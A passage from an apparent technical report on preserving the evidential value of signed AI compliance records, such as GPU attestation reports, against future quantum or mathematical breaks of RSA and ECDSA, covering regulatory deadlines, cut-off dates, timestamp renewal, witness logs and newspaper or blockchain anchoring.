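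RSA-2048, which some verifiers use for their tokens, would probably become breakable at about the same stage. In these designs, breaking it takes fewer logical qubits (1,399) than breaking P-384 but a much longer run. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes another route, which divides the calculation among six processors and a quantum memory.

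The estimates may well fall further. An open competition called ECDSA.fail invites people to improve the step that adds two points, and Guang and colleagues report that entrants have cut the product of its qubit and gate counts by 86%. Żarski and colleagues describe this progress as partly AI-assisted.

### The official deadlines

NIST, the agency that sets cryptographic standards for the US government, published the final version of its transition report, IR 8547, in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, NIST will deprecate the old public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Data owners may keep using a deprecated algorithm if they assess and accept the risk, but they may not use a disallowed one for the purpose in question.

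Other US rules set earlier dates for sensitive systems. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, and the White House's *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) require federal high-value assets, high-impact systems and other priority systems to use quantum-safe methods for agreeing encryption keys by 31 December 2030 and quantum-safe signatures by 31 December 2031. For national security systems, the National Security Agency (NSA) generally requires new purchases to support its quantum-safe algorithms from January 2027.

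NIST notes that earlier changes of algorithm took 10 to 20 years, so these dates reflect how slowly organisations can move as well as how worried the government is. They are not forecasts of when the signatures will be broken, and they don't bind most private companies. A developer that sells nothing to the US government could still be signing its compliance logs with ECDSA in 2036 without breaking any of these rules.

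A ban on making new signatures doesn't necessarily stop anyone from checking old ones. NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) describes a future period of "controlled legacy use" before the old algorithms disappear. NIST uses the term for work on data that is already protected, such as verifying an existing signature. It took this approach with 1024-bit RSA, telling federal agencies to stop signing with such keys after 2013 but letting them continue to verify signatures already made. The same treatment would make sense for ECDSA, since agencies hold many signed files that they will need to read, but permission to verify a signature wouldn't make the result more reliable.

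### A break that needs no quantum computer

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies confirmed that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but didn't name the algorithms. After assessing the findings with the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They also expected such capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states.

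The NSA sounded more alarmed in its own announcement the same day. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two positions are compatible, because a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread. But the joint statement is limited reassurance for archives, which have to withstand attacks many years from now, and a forger who recovers a single provisioner key can invent records for thousands of chips.

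It is unclear whether the findings weaken RSA or elliptic curves. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* connects the announcement to recent work on lattices, including results Anthropic published that week about two of the replacement algorithms. But eight companies, including Anthropic, responded by urging organisations to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible, which would be odd advice if the undisclosed findings mainly threatened those standards. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 because of "new information". Both reactions would fit a weakness in the older algorithms, but a cautious company might have done the same after reading only the public statements.

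Mathematicians have broken signature and encryption schemes without a quantum computer. Żarski and colleagues list several, including SIKE, a candidate for protecting encryption keys that was broken on an ordinary computer in 2022. Most of these schemes were new, while RSA and elliptic curves have survived decades of study, so a sudden collapse looks unlikely based on past evidence. But that evidence comes from the work of human mathematicians, and it may be a weaker guide to what AI systems will find.

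A mathematical break would also be harder to see coming. Google's attack requires a machine with hundreds of times more qubits than today's, and other people can observe the money, staff and suppliers needed to build it. A new algorithm could run on rented computers. A thief could also copy it, and CBS News notes that AI companies have recently been vulnerable to hacking. However, an algorithm that solves factoring may not solve the elliptic-curve problem, while a large quantum computer solves both.

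### Why the date may stay secret, and how to choose a cut-off

A forger gains by hiding a break, and honest researchers now have a reason to be discreet too. Babbush and colleagues think it has become prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks while still publishing how much computing they need. They compare this with *responsible disclosure*, in which someone who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet until the maker has fixed it. Such an embargo usually lasts a few months. Nobody can patch a signature from 2028, so an embargo that protected old records would have no obvious end.

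The signatures may be broken years before the public learns of it. An archive that waits for an announcement before it stops trusting them would accept any forgeries made in between. The parties would also be left to argue about when the break happened. A developer would favour a late date if its records looked good, and an early one if it wanted to disown them.

The alternative is for regulators to fix a *cut-off date* in advance, after which a classical signature without other protection no longer counts as proof. The cut-off has to apply to the day by which someone independent can vouch that the record existed, because a forger can choose the date written in the record. Suppose the cut-off is 31 December 2030. A report dated 2028 that an outside archive received in 2029 would still count. The same report wouldn't count if the developer first showed it in 2036 with nothing but its signature.

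An early cut-off requires record keepers to get their records independently dated sooner, but with a few years' notice this takes little effort and no genuine records are lost. A late cut-off may admit forgeries that nobody can identify afterwards. It is therefore better to choose a date well before the likely break, and the end of 2030 is a reasonable choice for AI records. NIST's deprecation period starts then, and users will have to justify continuing with the old algorithms. With a cut-off in 2035, regulators would be accepting, as sole proof, a kind of signature that the US government had stopped trusting on its own priority systems four years earlier.

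Regulators could bring the date forward if the news worsened, as Cloudflare did with its migration, but they couldn't safely rely on this because the news might come after the signatures had been broken. They also shouldn't push the date back merely because no break has been announced.

### How long the records have to last

A record made at time t₀ and needed for L years is exposed if the break date falls before t₀ + L. So if the break comes in year B, the existing records at risk are those made after B − L.

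The EU AI Act gives two different values for L. Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but they need to keep its automatically generated logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. The Export Administration Regulations, which govern US exports of AI chips, require companies to keep transaction records for five years, and the general time limit for civil penalties is also five years. Congress extended the time limit for US sanctions violations to ten years in April 2024, and the Treasury lengthened its record-keeping rule to match in March 2025.

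| Records | Minimum period | Exposed if the break comes at the end of 2031 | Exposed if it comes at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | 10 years from market launch | Systems launched from 2022 | Systems launched from 2026 |
| EU automatic logs | 6 months | Logs from mid-2031 | Logs from mid-2035 |
| US export records | 5 years | Transactions from 2027 | Transactions from 2031 |
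| US sanctions records | 10 years | Transactions from 2022 | Transactions from 2026 |

With a ten-year retention period, even if the signatures were not broken until the end of 2035, the break would affect records that companies are making now. The EU period also starts at market launch, not when the record is made. If a developer attests its GPUs during a training run in 2027 and launches the system in 2029, any attestation records in the documentation have to remain reliable until 2039.

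The six-month rule looks reassuring in the table only because the law lets providers delete logs so early. A regulator asking in 2036 about a system's behaviour in 2028 would need the provider to have chosen to keep the logs. For logs kept longer than six months, L is the longer period.

The test shows when a signature stops being enough on its own. Other evidence may still support the record after the break date, and the incentive to forge it depends on what it records. Someone with an expensive quantum computer is unlikely to forge a sales invoice for ten GPUs, but forged evidence that a developer stayed under a computing limit could be very valuable.

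### Can signatures wait?

Many people who plan the move to quantum-safe cryptography put encryption first and signatures later. Moody and colleagues gave "harvest now, decrypt later" as one of the main reasons for urgency, since every year of delay exposes more secrets. Forging a signature doesn't reveal any secrets. If a visitor's browser checks a website's signature when it connects, a quantum computer built in 2035 can't be used to impersonate the site in 2028. The US deadlines also put signatures a year after key agreement.

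Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can switch key exchange now with little difficulty, whereas authentication, which relies on signatures and certificates, remains the hard part. Every certificate issuer has to change, along with every program and device that checks certificates. An organisation with limited staff would be sensible to switch key exchange first, since that is both easy and urgent.

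This reasoning depends on the reader checking the signature soon after it is made, which isn't true of an archive. A stored attestation report is more like an encrypted message that must stay secret for ten years than a website login. The longer someone postpones protecting such records, the more of them are exposed, just as with secrets sent under weak encryption.

Hardware also takes time to change, which is another reason not to wait. A chip's fused identity key can't be replaced, so an ECDSA chip sold in 2027 may still depend on that key in 2033. Moody and colleagues note that makers must upgrade or redesign cryptographic hardware to handle the new algorithms, which often have larger keys. Even if every chip made from 2028 used quantum-safe signatures, data centres would keep producing classical signatures for as long as they ran older machines.

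However, a developer could protect its archives without changing all of that hardware before the break date. It could leave its GPUs' signatures as they are for some years, provided that it had its records independently dated soon after they were made.

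## How does a trusted timestamp protect an old signature?

A *trusted timestamp* is a statement by a third party that a given hash existed at a given time. A developer who gets one for an attestation record in 2026 can show a regulator in 2036 that the record is at least ten years old, even if someone has since recovered the chip's key. However, most timestamps carry a classical signature themselves, so the protection lasts only if someone adds a newer stamp before the old one can be forged. Archivists call this *renewal*.

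### How a record gets its stamp

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defined the protocol that most timestamp services follow, usually known by its number, RFC 3161. The provider, called a *timestamping authority*, has an accurate clock and a signing key that it uses only for timestamps. A developer would stamp an attestation record as follows.

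1. The developer hashes the record and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function, usually with a nonce. The record itself stays with the developer.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It should refuse if it considers the function weak, but it must not examine the hash in any other way.
3. The authority writes a short statement containing the hash, the nonce, the time, a serial number that it never reuses and a code for the policy it follows. It signs this statement and returns it as a *token*.
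4. The developer checks the authority's signature and certificate, and makes sure that the token contains the right hash and nonce.

The token may also give the clock's accuracy. If the time is noon and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01.

The authority sees only a hash, so a developer can get a false log entry stamped as easily as an accurate one. The stamp only stops the developer from later backdating the entry.

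Adams and colleagues advise timestamping a signature within minutes or hours of making it. To check the signature years later, a verifier first checks the timestamp token's own signature and confirms that the token belongs to the signature being checked. The verifier then checks that the signer's certificate was valid and unrevoked at the time given in the token.

The date used to check the signature comes from the timestamp authority, so a forger can't choose it by writing it into the record. If NVIDIA revokes a chip's certificate in 2035, a report stamped in 2028 still counts, but a forgery made in 2036 has no genuine 2028 stamp.

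A timestamp proves a record existed by the stamped time, but the record may be older. NVIDIA's reports contain no time, so a developer could hide a firmware change in 2028 by stamping a genuine report that the chip signed in 2026. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain that proving a document was made after a certain moment requires including something nobody could have predicted before then. The verifier could do this by using a 256-bit hash of the authority's latest token as the nonce for the next report. The chip must then have signed the report after the authority issued that token and before the authority stamped the report.

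### The authority's signature can fail too

Most authorities sign their tokens with RSA or ECDSA. Someone who recovers an authority's private key can issue tokens for any hash with any date. A forger in 2036 who wants a false report dated 2028 with a matching timestamp therefore needs two keys, the chip's and the authority's, instead of one.

Adams and colleagues say that if someone steals an authority's key, the authority has to revoke its certificate, after which nobody can trust any token signed with that key. They suggest telling the genuine tokens from backdated ones by using a log of every token the authority issued, or a second token for the same record from a different authority.

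The log would still help after a quantum attack, as long as it survived and the forger couldn't alter it. The second token would be less useful if both authorities used classical signatures, because the attacker could calculate both keys. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, warn that a stolen key affects one authority but a broken algorithm affects every authority that uses it. They recommend keeping at least two sets of timestamps, from authorities that use different signature algorithms, with a different hash function for each set.

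### Linked stamps

A timestamping authority could also cheat by issuing a false date. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to prevent this even if the authority colluded with a client. Their main solution was to link the stamps. Each certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the client's number and the hash of the client's document, together with the same details from the previous certificate and a hash of that certificate's linking data.

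Suppose the service issued certificate 517 to one client in 2028 and certificate 518 to another client just afterwards. Certificate 518 contains the hash of the document behind certificate 517. To replace that document in 2036, the service would have to either break the hash function or forge a run of later certificates longer than the most suspicious checker would follow.

Haber and Stornetta point out that linking establishes the times without relying on digital signatures. A quantum computer therefore wouldn't undermine it, as long as other clients had kept their certificates or someone had published a later link where nobody could change it.

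Their other proposal would not survive a quantum attack. It uses the document's hash to pick k other clients at random, and each of them signs the hash and the current time. If half of all clients are corrupt and k is 80, a cheat would have to try about 2⁸⁰ versions of a document to find one whose witnesses are all accomplices. That is ample protection against corrupt clients, but the stamp is only a list of signatures, so anyone who could calculate the witnesses' private keys could forge it.

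Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain of links with a Merkle tree, so each client needs to keep only a few hashes. They also worked out how to renew evidence before it fails. If someone timestamps a document D together with its signature σ while nobody can forge σ, the pair remains good evidence after the signature scheme breaks, because only the legitimate signer could have made σ by the time of the stamp. Similarly, if C is an earlier timestamp on D, stamping the pair (D, C) while the method behind C is still sound preserves the date in C.

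Haber and Stornetta had mentioned renewal in 1991 but proposed stamping only C. This fails if the old hash function breaks. C contains the hash of D, not D itself, so someone who found another document with the same hash could attach both C and its new stamp to that document. Stamping D as well, with a better hash function, prevents this.

### Two kinds of renewal

Gondrom and colleagues built these ideas into RFC 4998, an internet standard for records that may need to last 30 years or more. An archive hashes its records into a tree and gets one timestamp for the Merkle root. It then renews this evidence in one of two ways, depending on which algorithm is about to fail.

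| | Timestamp renewal | Hash-tree renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The authority's signature algorithm is weakening or its certificate is about to expire | The hash function used in the tree is weakening |
| What the new stamp covers | The old token | Every record and all its earlier evidence |
| Must the archive read the records? | No | Yes |

To renew a timestamp, the archive hashes the old token and gets a new stamp on the hash. The old token contains the root, which still commits the archive to every record, so the archive doesn't need to open the records. It can also combine many old tokens in a new tree and cover them all with one stamp.

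In a hash-tree renewal, the archive has to read every record again because the old root is no longer reliable. For each record d, it calculates H(d) and H(a), where H is the new hash function and a is all the earlier evidence for that record. It hashes the two results together, uses these combined hashes as the leaves of a new tree, and gets a timestamp on the new root. This applies Bayer and colleagues' method of stamping the pair (D, C) to each record.

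Against a quantum computer, an archive that uses SHA-384 would need only the less laborious renewal, because that hash function would remain secure. An archive whose trees use an obsolete hash function such as SHA-1 would also need the more laborious renewal.

If the keeper deletes one record, the proofs for the others still work. This is useful when a retention period ends, but it also means the timestamps won't stop a keeper from deleting an inconvenient record. A hash-tree renewal also can't protect a record that the archive has lost.

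After each renewal, only the algorithms behind the latest stamp need to stay secure. *Renewing cryptographic timestamps* advises renewing as soon as anyone doubts the hash function, without waiting for proof of a break. This advice applies even more to signatures, because a quantum break may stay secret.

### A record from 2026, checked in 2036

Someone must stamp the chip's signature before anyone can forge it. Renewal then works only if each new stamp is made before anyone can forge the previous one, and the final check takes place before anyone can forge the latest stamp.

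The example below uses two quantum-safe signatures, SLH-DSA and ML-DSA-87, which is the largest version of NIST's lattice-based standard, ML-DSA.

| Date | Event | Must happen before anyone can forge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026, noon | The chip signs a report with ECDSA | Not applicable |
| 10 March 2026, 1 p.m. | Stamp 1, signed with RSA | ECDSA |
| 3 June 2030 | Stamp 2, signed with ML-DSA-87, covers stamp 1 | RSA |
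| 2 May 2034 | Stamp 3, signed with SLH-DSA, covers stamp 2 | ML-DSA-87 |
| 1 September 2036 | A regulator checks the record | SLH-DSA |

Suppose that a quantum computer can forge both RSA and ECDSA signatures from January 2032. The regulator checks the stamps in September 2036, starting with stamp 3. Nobody can forge SLH-DSA signatures at that time, so stamp 3 is genuine and stamp 2 existed in May 2034. Nobody could forge ML-DSA-87 signatures then, so stamp 2 is also genuine and stamp 1 existed in June 2030. RSA was still secure then, so the date in stamp 1 is correct and the report existed on 10 March 2026. ECDSA was secure on that day too, so the chip must have signed the report, even though ECDSA signatures became forgeable in 2032.

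If the break came in January 2030 and nobody announced it, every signature would still pass in 2036. But a forger would have had five months to make a false report, forge an RSA stamp dated March 2026 and get both into the archive before the June renewal. A regulator would accept the record, which might be forged, unless they learned the true break date and had to reject it.

The developer could have avoided this by getting stamp 2 in 2027, or on the same day as stamp 1. Waiting until the old signature is nearly obsolete saves very little, since one stamp can cover a whole archive.

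If the developer had skipped stamp 1 and stamped the report for the first time in June 2030, the regulator would still know that the chip had signed it, because ECDSA was secure at the time. But the regulator wouldn't know whether the chip had signed it in 2026 or 2029.

### Laundering a forgery

A forger can *launder* a false record by using a genuine new timestamp to make it look more trustworthy. Suppose that in 2036 a forger recovers a chip's private key and signs a false report, then recovers an old timestamping authority's RSA key and signs a token dated March 2026. The forger sends a hash of the whole bundle to an honest authority that uses ML-DSA. That authority cannot tell what the hash represents, and it correctly confirms that the hash existed in 2036. The bundle now has three valid signatures, including a quantum-safe one.

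The ML-DSA stamp's date is correct, but it doesn't confirm the older date underneath. A regulator should ignore dates that exist only in classical signatures and look for the earliest date that a quantum attacker couldn't have forged, which may come from a quantum-safe stamp or from a copy that someone independent kept. The record counts only if that date is no later than the cut-off. With a cut-off at the end of 2030, stamp 2 in the 2026 example passes with nearly seven months to spare, and the forger's stamp from 2036 fails by more than five years.

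Checking old signatures again before stamping them wouldn't prevent the laundering of forged records. *MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017) describes notaries who verify a document's signatures and earlier stamps before signing it themselves. This catches damaged files and failed signatures, but a quantum forger's signatures pass the same tests as genuine ones. A notary could stop laundering only by refusing records that had no reliable evidence from before the cut-off date. The notary would also have to see the records, which may be confidential, and readers would have to trust the notary's judgement.

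The rule also excludes genuine records whose keepers didn't act in time, because nothing distinguishes them from laundered ones.

### Stamping the certificates and revocation replies

To check a chip's report in 2036, a verifier needs the certificates that connect the chip's key to NVIDIA and evidence that NVIDIA hadn't revoked them in 2026. By 2036 the online status service may have closed or changed its format. A saved reply has its own signature, which a forger with the service's key could reproduce. The forger could then change a 2026 reply from "revoked" to "good" without altering the chip's report. The archive therefore has to save the replies in 2026 and put them under the same timestamp as the report.

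In RFC 4998, several files, such as a document and its signature, can form a *data group*. The archive hashes each file, joins the hashes, and hashes the result to make one leaf of the tree. For an H100, the group would contain the report, the five certificates, the signed manifests with the expected firmware hashes, and the revocation replies. Many of these files would be the same for thousands of chips, so the archive would need only one copy of each shared file.

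The stamping authority's certificates need the same protection. Maniatis, Giuli and Baker explain in *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* that adding the authority's public key and certificates to the bundle isn't enough, because certification authorities come and go and each vouches for its own root certificate. Someone with a quantum computer could recover a certification authority's key and use it to issue a certificate, backdated to 2026, for a timestamping authority that never existed.

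Maniatis and colleagues proposed Prokopius, a network of independent servers that would keep dated copies of public keys. In simulations with 148 servers, the network could record a new set of keys every couple of days, even when an attacker did the most damage their model allowed. A regulator could more simply keep and timestamp a list of the authorities and root certificates it accepts each year.

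RFC 4998 (Gondrom et al.) requires archives to preserve the certificates and revocation data needed to check each stamp, and advises storing this data inside the stamp. A later renewal hashes the whole stamp, so it covers this data too. The RFC also has a separate field for such data, but no timestamp protects that field, and readers must verify its contents another way.

One revocation reply may not be enough, because a thief could use a stolen key for several days before its owner notices. A reply saved within an hour of the signature would then show nothing wrong. Adams and colleagues allow a waiting period in which a signer can report a stolen key. Weinert and colleagues include revocation data collected when the archive renews a stamp. An archive could combine these approaches by saving one reply immediately and another some weeks later, though neither would reveal a quantum attack that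 nobody had noticed.

Old archives often lack this material. According to *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era*, by CENSUS, a security company that builds preservation systems, collections mix several signature formats, often with incomplete validation data or revocation services that are no longer available. An archive that starts collecting AI records now can avoid the problem by saving all the material on the first day.

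### What the security proofs assume

Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann (2016), in *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection*, proved that a renewed chain of timestamps is secure under certain assumptions. The attacker in their model has unlimited time, gains computing power over the years and may acquire a quantum computer. The attacker can also request timestamps from authorities, and receives an authority's private key once that authority's validity period ends. The attacker wins by producing evidence a verifier accepts that a document existed at a time before the attacker had hashed it.

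They showed that the attacker's chance of success is at most c times the combined chance of breaking any of the services during its validity period, where c is the maximum length of the evidence. Adding more services and hashes therefore weakens the guarantee slightly. In their example with 65,536 services and c = 256, evidence built from components with 128 bits of security has 104 bits, so an attack would take about 2¹⁰⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. With 192-bit components, the evidence has 168 bits. Three stamps with about 30 hashes each would use about 90 of the 256 hashes allowed, so AI records would lose little security.

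Geihs and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- Every authority reads its clock honestly and signs the correct time.
- The archive replaces every algorithm before it becomes insecure, and no algorithm breaks unexpectedly.
- The hash function behaves like an ideal random one, which no real function does exactly.

The third assumption is the least worrying in practice, since cryptographers often use it and later work has looked for a more realistic one. *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) uses preimage awareness, which roughly means that someone who commits to a hash and later produces a matching document must have known the document when they committed to the hash.

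The second assumption is the hard one to meet for compliance records, because the archive has to know in advance when RSA and ECDSA will fail. The mathematical proof shows that an archive is safe if it renews its timestamps before then, but it can't predict the date, so the archive has to schedule renewals cautiously enough that they will probably be in time.

### The cost for 100,000 chips

A fleet of 100,000 chips, each making an attestation record every hour, would produce 876 million records in a year. If each record had its own ML-DSA-87 signature of 4,627 bytes, the signatures would take up about 4 terabytes. A Merkle tree could instead cover all the records with one root and one timestamp. Since 2³⁰ is just over a billion, the proof for any one record would contain 30 hashes, or 1,440 bytes with SHA-384.

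The keeper can store the whole tree and produce a proof from it whenever a regulator asks for one, rather than storing 876 million separate proofs. The tree has about 1.75 billion hashes and takes about 84 gigabytes, roughly 2% of the space for individual signatures.

Building a new tree every hour would be better than building one for the whole year, which would leave a record from January without a stamp until December. Each hourly tree would cover 100,000 records, and a proof would need 17 hashes (816 bytes). The keeper would collect 8,760 stamps a year, which would take up about 88 megabytes if each stamp with its certificates took 10 kilobytes.

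To renew those stamps, the keeper could put all 8,760 in a second tree with a single quantum-safe stamp at the top. This would add 14 hashes to each proof, bringing it to 31 hashes, or 1,488 bytes, plus the two stamps. The keeper could do this every month, or even every day, with little overhead.

A hash-tree renewal would take more work. If each record with its unshared files took up 10 kilobytes, the keeper would have to read 8.8 terabytes. A single hard drive reading 200 megabytes a second could do this in about 12 hours. Finding old tapes and scattered copies would probably take longer than the calculation.

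The cost of stamping therefore does little to justify leaving AI records unprotected. It is harder to save the right files and to get the developer, cloud provider and regulator to agree on which timestamp authorities they will accept.

### Renewal in practice

Archives have used renewal for years, though not yet to cope with a quantum attack. Germany's Trust Services Act requires holders of data with qualified electronic signatures to protect the data again, where necessary, before the existing signatures, seals or stamps lose their security value. The country's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a technical guideline, TR-03125, for archives that preserve signed data as evidence, which uses the evidence records and hash trees of RFC 4998.

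Estonia's older signed documents used a format called DDOC, which relied on SHA-1, a weakening hash function. The state provided a program, TeRa, that puts these files in a new container with a fresh timestamp. Because the hash function was the problem, the new timestamp had to cover the whole file, not just the old evidence. Estonia's experience shows that ordinary organisations can renew old files with suitable software, but SHA-1 had been under public suspicion for years, and a secret quantum break might give no such warning.

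Software for AI archives is already available. Bouncy Castle, a widely used open-source cryptography library, has separate functions for renewing timestamps and hash trees, according to its *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documentation. Keyfactor reports that version 1.72 of the library can also cover a group of documents with one timestamp by using a Merkle tree. CENSUS notes that long-term preservation of signatures is a regulated trust service in the EU, so a developer could hire a provider instead of running its own system.

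It is unclear whether anyone can buy a quantum-safe timestamp in 2026. RFC 3161 doesn't tie authorities to RSA or ECDSA, so an authority could sign its tokens with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA without changing the protocol. Suppliers may be testing such services, but there is no good evidence that a publicly accredited authority offers one for routine use. CENSUS presents quantum-safe timestamps as the eventual goal of renewal.

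Linked timestamping is a partial substitute because its dates depend on hash functions. Maniatis and colleagues describe services that group documents into rounds of about a second and publish a value covering those rounds in a newspaper about once a week. Even with a quantum computer, such a service could falsify a date by at most a week.

A developer can get an ordinary RSA or ECDSA stamp now and publish its roots as extra protection. It can then add a quantum-safe stamp as soon as a reliable authority offers one, without waiting for the cut-off date.

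## What can independent witnesses add?

A timestamp stays in the record keeper's archive, so a reader in 2036 has to judge it by its signature. A *witness* is an independent party that receives and keeps Merkle roots as the record keeper issues them. If a witness still has a root from 2028, the reader can check the record against it without relying on any signature from 2028.

### How a witness follows a log

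Suppose a developer has the same fleet of 100,000 chips, each making one attestation record an hour. Every hour, the developer adds the new records to the end of a single log, calculates a Merkle root for the whole log, and signs a short message called a *checkpoint*, which contains the root and the number of records so far. The developer keeps the records and sends the checkpoint to every witness.

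The witness has to check that the new root extends the last one, meaning that the developer added records without changing earlier ones. It can do this without seeing the records. If the log had four records and now has six, the new root is H(R₄ ‖ X), where R₄ is the old root and X is a hash covering records five and six. The developer sends X, and the witness hashes its own copy of R₄ together with X. If the result equals the new root, the first four records haven't changed. For a log of a billion records, the developer has to send at most 31 hashes.

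The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification that Google's witnesses follow, also requires the developer to start from the last checkpoint the witness accepted. Otherwise, the developer could continue from last month's root and drop everything logged since. If the checks succeed, the witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped *countersignature*. By countersigning, the witness attests that this was the longest consistent version of the log it had seen by then.

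*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), one person's draft and not yet a standard, proposes rules for keepers who want their records to stay private. The keeper declares a maximum interval between checkpoints, so a witness notices if one is missing. The developer can backdate a record by at most that interval plus the time a checkpoint takes to reach the witness, which is slightly over an hour in this example.

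### Witness cosigning, from CoSi to 2026

Witness cosigning was designed for authorities that issue certificates, timestamps and software updates. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop someone who had stolen an authority's key from using it in secret. If readers accept only statements that enough witnesses have countersigned, the thief must either steal the witnesses' keys too or show the false statement to honest witnesses.

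Thousands of separate countersignatures would take up a lot of space, so their system, CoSi, combines them into one of under 100 bytes. Each witness i has a private key xᵢ and a public key xᵢG. To sign a statement S, the process is:

1. Each witness picks a secret number vᵢ and sends the point vᵢG. The leader adds these points to get V.
2. The leader sends back c = H(V ‖ S).
3. Each witness returns rᵢ = vᵢ − cxᵢ, and the leader adds these numbers to get r. The signature is (c, r).
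4. A reader adds the witnesses' public keys to get X, calculates rG + cX, which equals V, and checks that hashing it with S gives c.

The witnesses pass partial sums up a tree, so the leader doesn't have to contact all of them directly. In tests with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds.

Combining the signatures also makes forgery easier for a quantum attacker. The combined public key X is a single point on the curve, and its private key is the sum of all the witnesses' private keys. One run of Shor's algorithm on X would therefore let the attacker forge the joint signature of all 8,000 witnesses.

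Current systems mostly use a few witnesses that each sign separately. These witnesses serve *transparency logs*, public append-only lists that let outsiders check which website certificates or software releases have been signed. Sigsum, an open-source logging project, gives its users a policy that lists the trusted logs and witnesses and sets how many witnesses must have countersigned. Google's TrustFabric team runs witnesses for development and staging. In April 2026 its website, Transparency.dev, reported that a production witness was still in preparation.

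These systems began with classical Ed25519 signatures, but some have started moving to quantum-safe ones. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the specification for the countersignature format, now recommends ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, for new deployments. According to Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, the staging witnesses already return ML-DSA-44 countersignatures. Sigsum uses only Ed25519, and its design deliberately offers no choice of algorithms.

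With ML-DSA-44, a countersignature grows from 64 bytes to 2,420. For seven witnesses and hourly checkpoints, the countersignatures take up about 148 megabytes a year, which is trivial for a company with 100,000 chips.

### The countersignature and the kept root

Suppose a witness received a developer's root at noon on 10 March 2028 and countersigned it with Ed25519. In 2036 someone with a quantum computer can calculate the witness's private key and countersign any root with that date. Transparency.dev concludes that witnesses become useless once their signatures are forgeable, which is true for a reader who has only the signatures. But the witness may still have its own copy of the root, and recovering its key doesn't change that copy.

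The regulator can ask each witness which root the developer sent it when the record was supposedly made. The developer supplies the record and its Merkle proof, and the regulator computes the root from them and compares it with the witnesses' answers. A forger would have to find a false record that produces a root the witnesses already hold, which means breaking the hash function.

The witness can answer with a new quantum-safe signature or a letter, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has broken its 2028 key. The evidence for the date is then that copies kept separately by several organisations agree.

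However, witnesses may not keep old roots, because the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires them to keep only the latest checkpoint for each log. That checkpoint is enough to stop a developer from inserting a record among those of 2028, because its root covers the whole log in order. But it doesn't show how long the log was in March 2028, so the witness can't confirm which records existed by then.

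Mih recommends that witnesses keep every checkpoint, and a regulator should make this a condition of accepting a witness. With SHA-384, ten years of hourly roots, dates and record counts would take less than 6 megabytes.

A stored root is only as reliable as the organisation that stores it. An employee could alter the file, or an intruder could log in with forged credentials, which may also depend on classical signatures. Witnesses should keep at least one copy offline, on paper or on storage that nobody can overwrite.

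A witness can also store a log's full contents instead of only its roots. *Transparency Log Mirrors* describes mirrors that do this and countersign only after saving the contents. This would protect against a developer losing or destroying its records, but the specification has mirrors publish their copies. To keep its records private, a developer could log only hashes, but the mirror then couldn't replace a lost record. Alternatively, the developer could give a regulator a full private copy.

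### Newspapers and blockchains

A record keeper can also put a hash somewhere that many people already keep copies of.

| Evidence | What it relies on | Precision of the date | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical countersignature | Nobody having recovered the witness's key | Seconds | A quantum break, even a secret one |
| Root kept by a witness | The witness's honesty and storage | About the interval between roots | Loss, intrusion, collusion or coercion |
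| Hash in a newspaper | Library copies and the hash function | Time between printed hashes | Loss of the proof linking the record to the hash |
| Hash in a Bitcoin block | Most mining power being honest, and the hash function | A few hours | A dishonest majority, or loss of the proof |

Customers of the company Surety send it only the hash of a file and receive a *seal*, which links that hash to a summary value that Surety prints in *The New York Times*. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* explains that a reader can check a seal using only the seal and the printed value, so the proof would still work if the company closed. The service has no signing keys to break, and it uses two hash functions in case one fails.

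The seal also gives a more precise time, from the US government's time service, but the newspaper proves only that the file existed before publication. A forger who wanted to insert a false record later would need to replace the printed page in libraries around the world. A SHA-384 root is only 96 characters long, so a regulator could use the same method without a supplier by printing the root in a monthly notice.

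OpenTimestamps, a free service created by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, puts hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain instead. It combines many users' hashes into a Merkle tree and puts the root in one Bitcoin transaction. The transaction becomes part of a *block*, which also contains the previous block's hash and a timestamp.

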